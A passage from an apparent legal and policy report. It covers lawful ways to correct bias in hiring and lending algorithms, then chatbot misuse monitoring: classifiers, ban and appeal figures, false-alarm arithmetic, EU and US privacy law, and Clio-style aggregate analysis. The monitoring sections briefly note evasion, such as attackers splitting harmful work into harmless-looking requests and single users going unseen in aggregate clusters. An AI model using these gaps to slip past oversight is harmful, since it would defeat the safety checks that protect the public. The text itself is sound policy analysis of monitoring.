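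These results are hypothetical, but separate pass marks can always close the gap, because the employer can move them until the rates match. None of the other corrections guarantees that. A real employer would know less than the table shows, since it sees how people perform only if it hires them. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the same problem in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

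### Better data

The first correction carries little legal risk because all applicants take the same test and nobody's sex affects the result. It can also improve the tool's accuracy enough to cover its cost. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to collect extra information when doing so reduces a disparity and the gain in accuracy covers the cost.

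Sometimes the company can reduce the bias by using the data it has to predict something else. The hospital software that overlooked sick Black patients predicted costs when it should have predicted illness. Black and colleagues give an example from American tax audits, where models had less disparate impact when researchers trained them to predict how much money an audit would bring in instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud.

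The practical test also reduces privacy, because it creates another record about each of 400 applicants, most of whom the employer will never hire. In Europe, the employer must show that it needs that record. This should be easy for a test that closely resembles the job, but it would be much harder for something like an applicant's social media history, even if that also narrowed the gap.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

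The second correction works because equally accurate models can make errors on different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. In the example, the old model and its replacement both pass 125 capable applicants, but the replacement passes 12 more women and 12 fewer men. The replacement is a "less discriminatory algorithm", a version of what American lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

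Such an alternative can decide a lawsuit under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. A rejected woman first shows that the tool has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, she can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its needs with less disparate impact.

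Whether a lender's model has a less discriminatory alternative can depend on what counts as "equally accurate". Black and colleagues describe the case of Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning to assess borrowers and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every combination of the model's inputs, varied the training settings, and identified several models with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the original model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy too much, and declined to follow the recommended approach. The work had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

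The law does not settle that disagreement. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. A company can also define good performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies, so Black and colleagues want companies to be required to justify their definitions.

Laufer and colleagues prove that models with less disparity exist in most reasonable settings. Finding one is computationally intractable in the worst case, but they argue this is unlikely to stop a company in practice. When they randomly generated alternatives of the same type as an existing model, some had less disparity on new data, occasionally with no loss of performance.

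A model can also look fairer on the data used to choose it than it will be on new applicants. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can memorise the right answer for everyone in one data set and pass equal shares of each group in another. It would look perfect on both data sets but be useless for anyone else. The problem is milder in ordinary searches, but if the employer compares fifty models on the same 400 people, the smallest gap will be partly due to luck and will probably widen with next year's applicants. The employer should therefore check the chosen model on people it did not use in the search. A court has no such fresh data, so Laufer and colleagues say it must judge whether the alternative would reasonably hold up in future, partly by considering how simple it is.

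#### Who should have to search?

Under Title VII, the rejected applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues want to give companies a duty to search for one, because developers already compare many models for accuracy and could compare disparities at the same time. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, would leave the burden on plaintiffs, as the party best placed to hold companies accountable, provided they can get the data for testing.

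That condition is hard to meet, partly because of privacy. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical plaintiff who asks for the training data and loses because the judge accepts that sharing it would reveal trade secrets and compromise users' privacy. They propose training as few as seven small models and using a formula to estimate the best combination of accuracy and equality that a model as large as the defendant's could reach. The plaintiff would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and its training set. A judge could grant that request more easily, but they have tested the method only on synthetic data, so a duty on developers looks more workable for now.

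### Separate pass marks and the firefighters' case

Title VII rules out the fourth correction for employers. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) forbids them to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A man with 62 points in the example could show that he would have had an interview if he were a woman. Even if the scores understate women's ability, so that women with 55 points do the job as well as men with 65, the ban still applies and the employer would have to repair the test.

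An employer can also break the law by discarding a test because of its results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and refused to use the results, so firefighters who had done well sued it for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that the city had acted because of race, whatever its motives. An employer may discard results because of race to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

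The pass rates fell far below the four-fifths mark, but they did not give New Haven a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable for disparate impact. It would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact, and the Court found no strong evidence of either. An employer that has searched for other models and documented an equally accurate one with less disparate impact may have the kind of evidence New Haven lacked.

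The timing of a correction also matters. In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Court objected to changing the outcome after candidates had prepared for a test whose rules they knew. An employer is therefore much safer if it compares models before using any of them than if it dislikes its list of 160 names and runs another model on the same applicants. Replacing the model for next year's applicants is probably closer to designing a test, since those applicants have no results to lose, but *Ricci* did not decide that question.

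### Is race-aware model design lawful?

The second and third corrections use group labels to design a rule but not to apply it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race as a plus factor in college admissions. It reasoned that because places are limited, a plus for some applicants disadvantages others. The majority also warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

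Black and colleagues argue that the ruling does not prevent developers from searching for fairer models. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not bind private companies directly, and the Court condemned the use of race to decide individual cases. A developer who compares the overall results of two models is not deciding any applicant's case by race. A federal appeals court took a similar view of neutral rules in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia high school's admissions policy that challengers said the board had adopted to change the school's racial make-up. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal.

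The argument about private companies is weaker than the argument about individual decisions. Harvard is also private, but the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through a statute that covers organisations receiving federal money. Two justices pointed out that Title VII uses nearly the same words as that statute.

On the opposite reading, a developer who picks a model because it passes more women and fewer men acts because of sex, as New Haven acted because of race. Title VII prohibits employment practices for which sex was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other reasons. Cen and colleagues report a narrower view, that algorithms should face disparate-treatment analysis if they take protected attributes as inputs. Under that view, the second and third corrections would probably not count as disparate treatment, because neither finished model receives an applicant's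 sex.

Another weakness of the third correction is that a model can satisfy the penalty by learning proxies. If more female than male applicants have nursing degrees, the model may reward nursing degrees even where they are irrelevant to the job. This would help some men and disadvantage some women with engineering degrees, but a court might still see a hidden preference for women. Fagan observes that there is no clear legal test for such variables and proposes one based on comparing algorithms. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

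A search among equally accurate models therefore seems defensible, particularly if every input is plausibly connected to the job. Training with labels is legally uncertain. In the example, it also means the employer loses one capable applicant, so a rejected man could argue that the employer accepted a worse tool to pass fewer men.

Whether a correction is lawful may depend on whether it concerns race or sex. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) notes that American courts apply strict scrutiny to the use of race and the less demanding intermediate scrutiny to gender. This difference helps a city or state agency that wants to correct a gap between men and women, but it does little for a private employer, because Title VII bans different cutoffs for both race and sex.

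### Cases and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

No American court appears to have decided whether a company may use race or sex in designing a fairer model. The closest case was a challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI Act by the AI company xAI, which the Justice Department asked to join in April 2026. The Department alleged that the Act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. If the first claim is right, disparate-impact law in general is in doubt. Justice Scalia predicted this conflict between disparate-impact law and equal protection in a concurring opinion in *Ricci*.

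The court did not rule on the claim. Three days after the department filed its complaint, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado to postpone the main arguments until the state finished its rules or replaced the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Colorado then replaced the law with one that drops many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of the claims moot, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

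Two other legal changes make corrections riskier. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a job discrimination claim. A man who loses an interview after a correction can now sue on equal terms anywhere in the country. Lenders have also lost a possible defence, because *Ricci* excuses race-conscious action only where disparate-impact liability is likely, and the federal regulator no longer recognises such liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A credit card company that adjusts its model by race could cite its liability under state law, but state law can't authorise what a federal statute forbids.

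### When measuring creates evidence

If the employer runs the search, finds the model that would pass 12 more women and keeps the old one because switching is inconvenient, its own files prove most of a rejected woman's case. Black and colleagues say that a rejected model might be evidence that the company knew of a fairer way to meet its needs and refused to use it. Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses" an alternative, which is hard to show if the employer never found one.

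A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against measuring bias unless the company has already committed to acting on the result. Direct evidence of how often this happens is scarce, because legal advice is confidential. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who work on algorithmic fairness or close to it for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Practitioners often lacked the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias, although some worked under laws that required them to collect it. The interviews show that data is missing, but not how much of the gap is due to fear of lawsuits.

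Failing to test a tool for bias is not a reliable defence against a discrimination claim. A plaintiff can demand the tool's decisions in court and calculate the disparity herself. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its AI lending model for disparate impact. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer that validates a selection test should also make a reasonable search for alternatives.

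Companies often respond by having lawyers commission the test, so that attorney-client privilege covers the report. The privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying decisions. It also weakens oversight, because the engineers who could fix the model may never see the report, and regulators and the public almost certainly won't. The special privilege for lenders' self-tests has a similar effect, since a lender loses the privilege if it publishes the results.

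The duty that Black and colleagues propose would change these incentives, because failing to search would itself count against the company. But the first step in their proposal is to collect or infer demographic data, and in most consumer lending the law still forbids the company to ask for that data.

### Positive action in the EU

European law instead distinguishes mainly between direct and indirect discrimination. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that direct discrimination requires no intent, while a company can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means. Gathering better data or switching to an equally accurate model changes a neutral practice, so it reduces the risk of indirect discrimination without treating anyone differently. A separate pass mark for women is direct discrimination against men, however good the reason, unless it qualifies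 as positive action.

The Court of Justice allows positive action only within narrow limits. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one. According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), the court's case law requires merit to remain the leading factor and allows preferential treatment only to break ties.

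A tie-breaker achieves little in a hiring tool. Suppose that four men and four women are tied for the last four interviews. Drawing lots would give women two of these places on average, and a preference for women would give them all four. The interview totals would change from 100 men and 60 women to 98 men and 62 women, raising the ratio of women to men from 0.60 to 0.63. A model that scores applicants to three decimal places will also produce hardly any ties.

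*The Neutrality Fallacy* also compares methods other than separate pass marks to quotas. If the data show a larger share of one group as qualified, any method that forces equal selection rates will produce a "hidden" quota. Training with sex labels could therefore be unlawful in Europe too, even though the finished model never receives anyone's sex.

The paper mainly argues that many corrections prevent discrimination and should not count as positive action, because the uncorrected model was never neutral. If women with 55 points perform as well as men with 65, a correction removes an error in the scores and gives women no advantage. This argument is convincing when the employer can demonstrate the error, but weaker when the only evidence is the gap in scores. An employer will often have little other evidence if it sees only how the people it hired perform. The Dutch decision that allowed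 the dating app Breeze to adjust its matching algorithm lends the argument some support, but it came from a national equality body and does not bind the Court of Justice.

### What "correction" means in Article 4a

Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets companies process sensitive data for the "detection and correction" of bias. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, once their duties begin, to take appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" biases. Article 4a lifts a ban in data protection law, but neither article changes the equality directives, so a correction that was direct discrimination before July 2026 is still direct discrimination.

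Suppose the employer's gap is between ethnic groups instead of between men and women. Article 4a lets the employer use ethnicity data from a sample of applicants to find the feature that causes the gap, compare alternative models and check whether the replacement works. The article can probably also cover training with ethnicity labels where that is strictly necessary, although the question about hidden quotas remains.

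Separate pass marks would be very hard to fit within Article 4a even without the equality directives. The employer would need to know every future applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the tool, and would use that data to decide about each of them. Article 4a requires the employer to restrict reuse of the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias, and an employer can't meet that condition if the correction always requires the data.

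## Reading user conversations to detect misuse

To detect misuse, software has to examine nearly everything people write to a chatbot, because a company can't know which conversations are harmful before checking them. Bias tests, by contrast, use data that people give on a form or that an analyst estimates. Monitoring conversations is legally riskier in the EU than in the United States, mainly because they contain so much sensitive data.

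### From a message to a ban

A misuse classifier is a model that scores prompts and responses for signs of prohibited use. If the score is high enough, the system can refuse to answer, warn the user or set the conversation aside for a person to read. Companies often check uploaded images by computing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and comparing it with the hashes of known child abuse images.

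OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default for customers who build products on its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. It lets some approved customers keep their content out of the logs, but still scans their images for child abuse material and holds suspicious ones for a person to check.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, for safety or for other purposes such as improving the model. Only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

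A company can set separate rules for scanning by software and reading by staff. Under one arrangement for business customers, OpenAI stores their content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

A banned Claude user can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate. The company's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives three example reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service.

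### What the published counts show

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
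| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million were for something a user wrote. Many may have been for opening accounts from unsupported countries.

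The reversals don't give an error rate, because innocent users who switch to another chatbot instead of appealing aren't counted, and Anthropic may reject some appeals that deserve to succeed. The figures also omit how many conversations Anthropic's staff read, which is the number most relevant to privacy. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis reports a similar gap in the companies' decisions to refer users to the police, with the criteria, volumes and error rates almost entirely hidden from the public.

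### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company scans 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier flags 99 percent of the harmful conversations and 0.1 percent of the others.

True flags: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

False flags: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Share of flags that are true: 990 / 101,000 ≈ 1 percent

The classifier rarely misclassifies a conversation, yet 99 of every 100 alarms are false because innocent conversations far outnumber harmful ones. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need about 8,400 hours and would read roughly 100,000 innocent conversations. If the 100 million conversations were a single day's traffic, the company would need more than a thousand full-time reviewers.

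Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would protect more people's privacy but catch very little misuse. Out of 2,000 flagged conversations, only about 20 would be harmful. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms, but the company would also miss more harmful conversations.

A second, slower classifier works better. Suppose it examines only the flagged conversations, confirms 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent ones. Staff would then read about 940 harmful conversations and 1,000 innocent ones, and the company would miss 60 of the original 1,000 harmful conversations.

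That result optimistically assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If one model misclassifies a novelist's poisoning scene, another may well do the same. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the innocent conversations the first one flagged, staff would read 20,000 innocent conversations to find the same 940 cases of misuse. The 99 percent detection rate is also optimistic, because attackers like those in Anthropic's espionage case split their work into requests that look harmless.

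A small error rate also adds up for each user. Someone who has 500 conversations a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, has a chance of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

of at least one false flag during the year. In practice the flags would probably fall mostly on people whose work or hobbies resemble misuse, such as nurses asking about overdoses or security researchers testing software.

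Hash matching largely avoids the base-rate problem, because an innocent picture rarely matches a known abuse image. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic filed in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for detecting new material. No comparable list of known material exists for fraud or bomb-making, so companies must rely on classifiers to detect them.

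### Legitimate interest in the EU

A European company needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds to run a misuse classifier. Consent is a poor choice, because the people the company most wants to find would refuse it. Legitimate interest fits better, and a company can strengthen its case that the monitoring is necessary by using software to narrow down the flagged chats before anyone reads them. It should also tell users plainly what it does, since scanning is less intrusive when people expect it.

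The EU's Court of Justice limited the legitimate-interest ground in C-252/21, its 2023 judgment in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that a private company like Meta can't, in principle, claim helping the police prevent and prosecute crime as its own legitimate interest, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A legal obligation could still justify processing data for that purpose. An AI company should therefore justify its scanning as a way to prevent abuse of its own product. The two aims overlap when the abuse is also a crime, but the ruling would count against a company that searched old chats for offences unconnected with its service.

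Users have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest, but the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. It can surely do so for misuse detection, because a scan that fraudsters could opt out of would be pointless.

Another GDPR rule can lead to people reading more conversations. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account needed for work might qualify. Having a person check the flagged conversation protects the user from a mistaken ban, but it also means a stranger reads the chat.

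The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this monitoring easier to justify. It lists preventing and detecting crime among its "recognised" legitimate interests, so a company that relies on that interest does not have to weigh it against users' rights, though the processing must still be necessary. Canada's federal privacy statute lets companies collect data without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or of the law, if asking for consent would compromise the evidence. This exception suits investigating a suspicious account better than scanning every user's conversations.

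### Health and politics in the same chat

Legitimate interest doesn't lift the Article 9 ban on processing special category data, and chats contain a lot of it. In C-252/21, Meta had linked users' visits to other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts. The court held that this counts as processing special category data if a visit reveals, for example, someone's health or sexual orientation, whether or not Meta was looking for that information. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

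Among 100 million conversations, some will mention a diagnosis, a prayer or a vote. On a strict reading of the judgment, the whole set then falls under Article 9, and none of the exceptions fits misuse scanning well. The exception for data that users have made public doesn't cover private chats. Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent, and users could withdraw it. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, and Article 4a of the AI Act covers only bias.

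The court explicitly treated Meta's intentions as irrelevant. This weakens the otherwise sensible argument that a fraud classifier is different because it makes no use of a user's illness, whereas Meta built profiles of people. Filtering out sensitive passages before the scan wouldn't solve the problem either, since the filter would have to process those passages to find them.

European regulators have not pressed the question. As Christakis observes, they and academics have concentrated on the data used to train models and paid much less attention to everyday conversations. A court would probably hesitate to rule that chatbot companies may not look for misuse at all. But until a court rules or a legislature creates an exception, the law is uncertain, and under the strictest reading, scanning conversations for misuse is prohibited. British law is more helpful, because the Data Protection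 Act 2018 includes conditions for processing sensitive data to prevent unlawful acts and to safeguard people at risk.

### Is talking to a chatbot a confidential communication?

The ePrivacy Directive's ban on intercepting communications is stricter than the GDPR where it applies. A company needs the users' consent or a law that authorises the interception, and legitimate interest is not enough. A chatbot company therefore needs to know whether the Directive covers its service as an electronic communications service.

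The definition comes from the EU's telecoms code, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018). It includes services that enable a "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information" between a finite number of persons, but excludes services that provide the content they transmit, which is much of what a chatbot does. According to the preamble in the European Parliament and Council's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018), interpersonal services cover only communications between natural persons (human beings). An ordinary conversation between one user and a model therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

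Users might counter by citing the same preamble, which covers communications with companies if a natural person takes part on at least one side. They could claim that writing to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI. The claim is weak because normally nobody at OpenAI reads or answers the message. It is stronger for an assistant inside a messaging app or a group chat, where people also write to each other, so a classifier that scans the whole chat reads protected messages.

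If this reading is right, EU law protects a confession sent to a friend more strictly than the same confession typed to a chatbot. To scan messages, a messaging company needs special permission in addition to complying with the GDPR, while a chatbot company only has to comply with the GDPR, though that has its own difficulties.

### The EU's temporary permission for scanning messages

Messaging and webmail services came under the ePrivacy Directive in December 2020. Some already searched voluntarily for child abuse material, so the EU passed a temporary exception in 2021 to let them continue, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension. In March 2026 it rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exception lapsed.

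The legislators then agreed on a replacement, which member states adopted on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that voluntary scanning is lawful again until 2028, but that the permission still excludes apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. With this encryption, only the people in a chat can read it.

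The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) sets conditions that address several of the problems above. A service must use the least intrusive technology available and consult its data protection authority beforehand, though it has a grace period for tools already in use. A person must confirm newly discovered images and suspected grooming before the service reports them. The service must publish its false-alarm figures and may keep data on a suspected case for at most 12 months. It still needs a legal ground under the GDPR.

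The permission would be of little use for general misuse detection even if it covered chatbots. It applies only to child sexual abuse, so it doesn't allow a search for fraud or hacking. Software that scans text may only detect patterns that suggest abuse and must not be able to deduce the substance of the messages, but a modern misuse classifier works by interpreting what the user means.

Negotiations on permanent rules are at a late stage. The temporary rules end on 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), which also reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent rules too. At least nine governments want to let services search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. *EU-Rat will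 für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled over the Parliament's demand for targeting and a judge's permission. The next round of talks is set for 8 December.

If legislators applied the Parliament's approach to chatbots, it would rule out the ordinary detection pipeline. Companies scan conversations to find out which users are suspicious, so they can't name those users in advance.

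### Wiretap and stored-communications law in the United States

A chatbot company has several defences under the federal Wiretap Act. The Act generally allows interception if one party consents, and the company is a party to the exchange. It can also obtain the user's consent through clear terms of service. A separate exception lets a communications provider's staff intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. Stopping someone from using an account for fraud fits that exception fairly well.

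The Stored Communications Act matters more for what happens after a provider reads a conversation. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are "contents of electronic communications" under the Act. For over twenty years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. A federal agent also cited the Act in a warrant application for ChatGPT records, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template.

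On this view, the police need a warrant to obtain chats, and a company may disclose them to others only under the Act's exceptions. But the Act lets a provider examine messages stored on its own service, so American law probably treats a chat with a model as a communication and lets the company read it. EU law probably does not treat the chat as a communication, but still restricts the company from reading it freely.

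#### The California suits

California's rule that everyone involved must consent is in its Invasion of Privacy Act, which lets plaintiffs claim $5,000 per violation. Many recent suits concern chatbots on the websites of businesses such as insurers, retailers and dental chains. Plaintiffs typically object to the role of the outside vendor that supplied the chatbot, rather than to the business reading the chat. They argue that the vendor is an eavesdropper because it could use the conversations for its own purposes, such as training. According to the law firm Jones Walker, courts have increasingly let suits proceed if the vendor was technically able to use the conversations this way, even if it never did.

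Consent helps only if users give it before data collection begins. Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green and Megan Archibald Co-Author Article in New York Law Journal* traces the suits to *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, in which a court rejected a website user's retroactive consent. Courts disagree on how broadly the theory applies. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a federal court let claims proceed against the maker of an AI voice assistant that took restaurant orders by telephone, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

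The theory could penalise safety monitoring. Suppose a retailer's chatbot runs on a supplier's model, and the supplier keeps the chats to look for misuse. A plaintiff could argue that the supplier is using the chats for its own purpose. The retailer can weaken that argument by telling customers at the start that the supplier keeps their chats, or by demanding a contract that bars the supplier from keeping them. Many legal departments would prefer the contract, which leaves the supplier with no chats to review.

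### Laws that presuppose scanning

Some newer laws can't work unless someone examines conversations. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicidal content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of referrals each year, without users' personal information. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York similarly requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts. Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in its last session, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) for JCOTS, the state's technology commission.

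Software can meet these duties without anyone reading a chat. It recognises a suicidal message, shows a crisis line's number and adds one to a counter. False alarms also do less harm here, because a user who sees an unnecessary telephone number is barely affected. An operator can therefore set a much lower threshold for a referral than for a ban or a human review.

A European operator that copied the system would face the Article 9 problem, since statements about suicidal thoughts are health data and the operator would be looking for them on purpose. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A distressed user who is typing normally may not meet that condition. It is unclear whether EU law permits the monitoring that California requires.

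Technology can also prevent operators from reading conversations. Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode, launched by Meta in May 2026, that processes chats with Meta AI inside hardware that Meta can't see into. He notes that a provider can't step in to prevent harm in a conversation it can't see. Meta could in principle run a classifier inside the hardware that shows users a crisis line, but no person could check whether the classifier was right, and users would have no reviewer to appeal to.

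### Clio and other aggregate analysis

Companies can learn a lot about misuse without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic's best-known tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which works in four steps.

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other personal details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
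3. A Claude model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without personal details. The system drops clusters with too few users or conversations.
4. A Claude model sorts the clusters into broader topics, and an automated check removes descriptions that might identify someone.

The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy. They also rated how much private information remained after each stage, and found hardly any in the final clusters. The ratings relied partly on a Claude model, which could miss the same details as the model that wrote the summaries. They are good evidence that Clio's output is fairly safe to read, but not a mathematical guarantee.

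Clio can reveal patterns that no classifier was built to detect, such as many accounts producing the same kind of spam. It can also improve the classifiers. If a classifier keeps flagging a cluster of harmless role-playing games, engineers can correct it without opening any player's chat.

A system that describes only clusters of similar conversations above a minimum size protects individual privacy, but for the same reason it can't find one dangerous person. If a single user asks how to poison a water supply, the system either drops that conversation because too few others resemble it or adds it to a larger cluster, perhaps about water treatment, whose description reflects what most of its conversations are about. Lowering the minimum size would make the dangerous user visible, but it would also expose the only person asking about a rare disease.

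Differential privacy, which *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies to this kind of analysis, quantifies the conflict. In its basic form, it ensures that adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the report would contain a warning about poisoning 1 percent of the time without the poisoner's conversation. With ε = 1, including that conversation could raise the probability to at most 2.7 percent. A report that reliably included a warning because of one conversation would break the guarantee.

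For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace Clio's clusters back to accounts. Clio then works as a search tool, and users' privacy depends on who has access. Even in ordinary use, Clio mainly reduces how many conversations people read. Its first step still processes every conversation, including sensitive passages, so a European company that copied it would need a legal ground and an exception to Article 9.

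### When false alarms fall on some groups more than others

The base-rate calculation gave every innocent conversation the same chance of a false flag, but a real classifier may wrongly flag some ways of writing more often than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models learned this bias from the people who labelled the tweets. Current misuse classifiers are far more capable, but they can learn the same bias if their training labels contain it.

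Suppose one ethnic group accounts for 5 million of the 100 million conversations, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.3 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone else's. The group would receive 15,000 of the 110,000 false flags, or 14 percent, though it has 5 percent of the conversations. Its members would lose accounts by mistake at a higher rate, and strangers would read a larger share of their chats. The EU's race equality directive covers services offered to the public, so a company would have to justify the difference or risk liability for indirect discrimination.

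A company can measure such a gap without anyone reading more conversations, because harmful conversations are so rare that a group's overall flag rate is almost the same as its false-alarm rate. Even if harm were ten times as common in one group, that would add only 0.01 percentage points to its flag rate. But the company has to know which users belong to the group, and chatbot companies rarely ask users for that information.

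A company can easily check whether it flags messages in Polish, or accounts in Nigeria, unusually often, because language, country and nationality are not in themselves special category data. Checking by ethnic origin is harder, because the American method of estimating race needs a surname and a home address, which a chatbot company may not have. The company could instead estimate ethnicity from a user's dialect, as Sap and colleagues did with tweets, but in Europe ethnic origin is special category data, and the company would be inferring it from private messages.

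Article 4a of the AI Act can lift the ban on using sensitive personal data to test a classifier for bias, but the company would first have to show that other data wouldn't work. One alternative that requires no personal data is to write the same harmless request in several dialects and compare the scores. This could show whether the classifier reacts to dialect itself, but not whether it reacts to subjects a group often discusses, such as an armed conflict in the country its members' families come from.

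To find that kind of bias, the company has to ask some real users about their ethnicity. If volunteers from the group had a total of 20,000 conversations, the company would expect about 60 flags at the higher rate and 20 at the lower. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if many people had contributed. With 1,000 conversations, it would expect three flags or one, which is too few to tell the rates apart. The test requires only a count of conversations and flags for each volunteer, so a company could use LinkedIn's method, in which one team holds the ethnicity data and another holds the counts. Neither team would have to read the conversations.

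## Keeping conversations to detect misuse spread over many sessions

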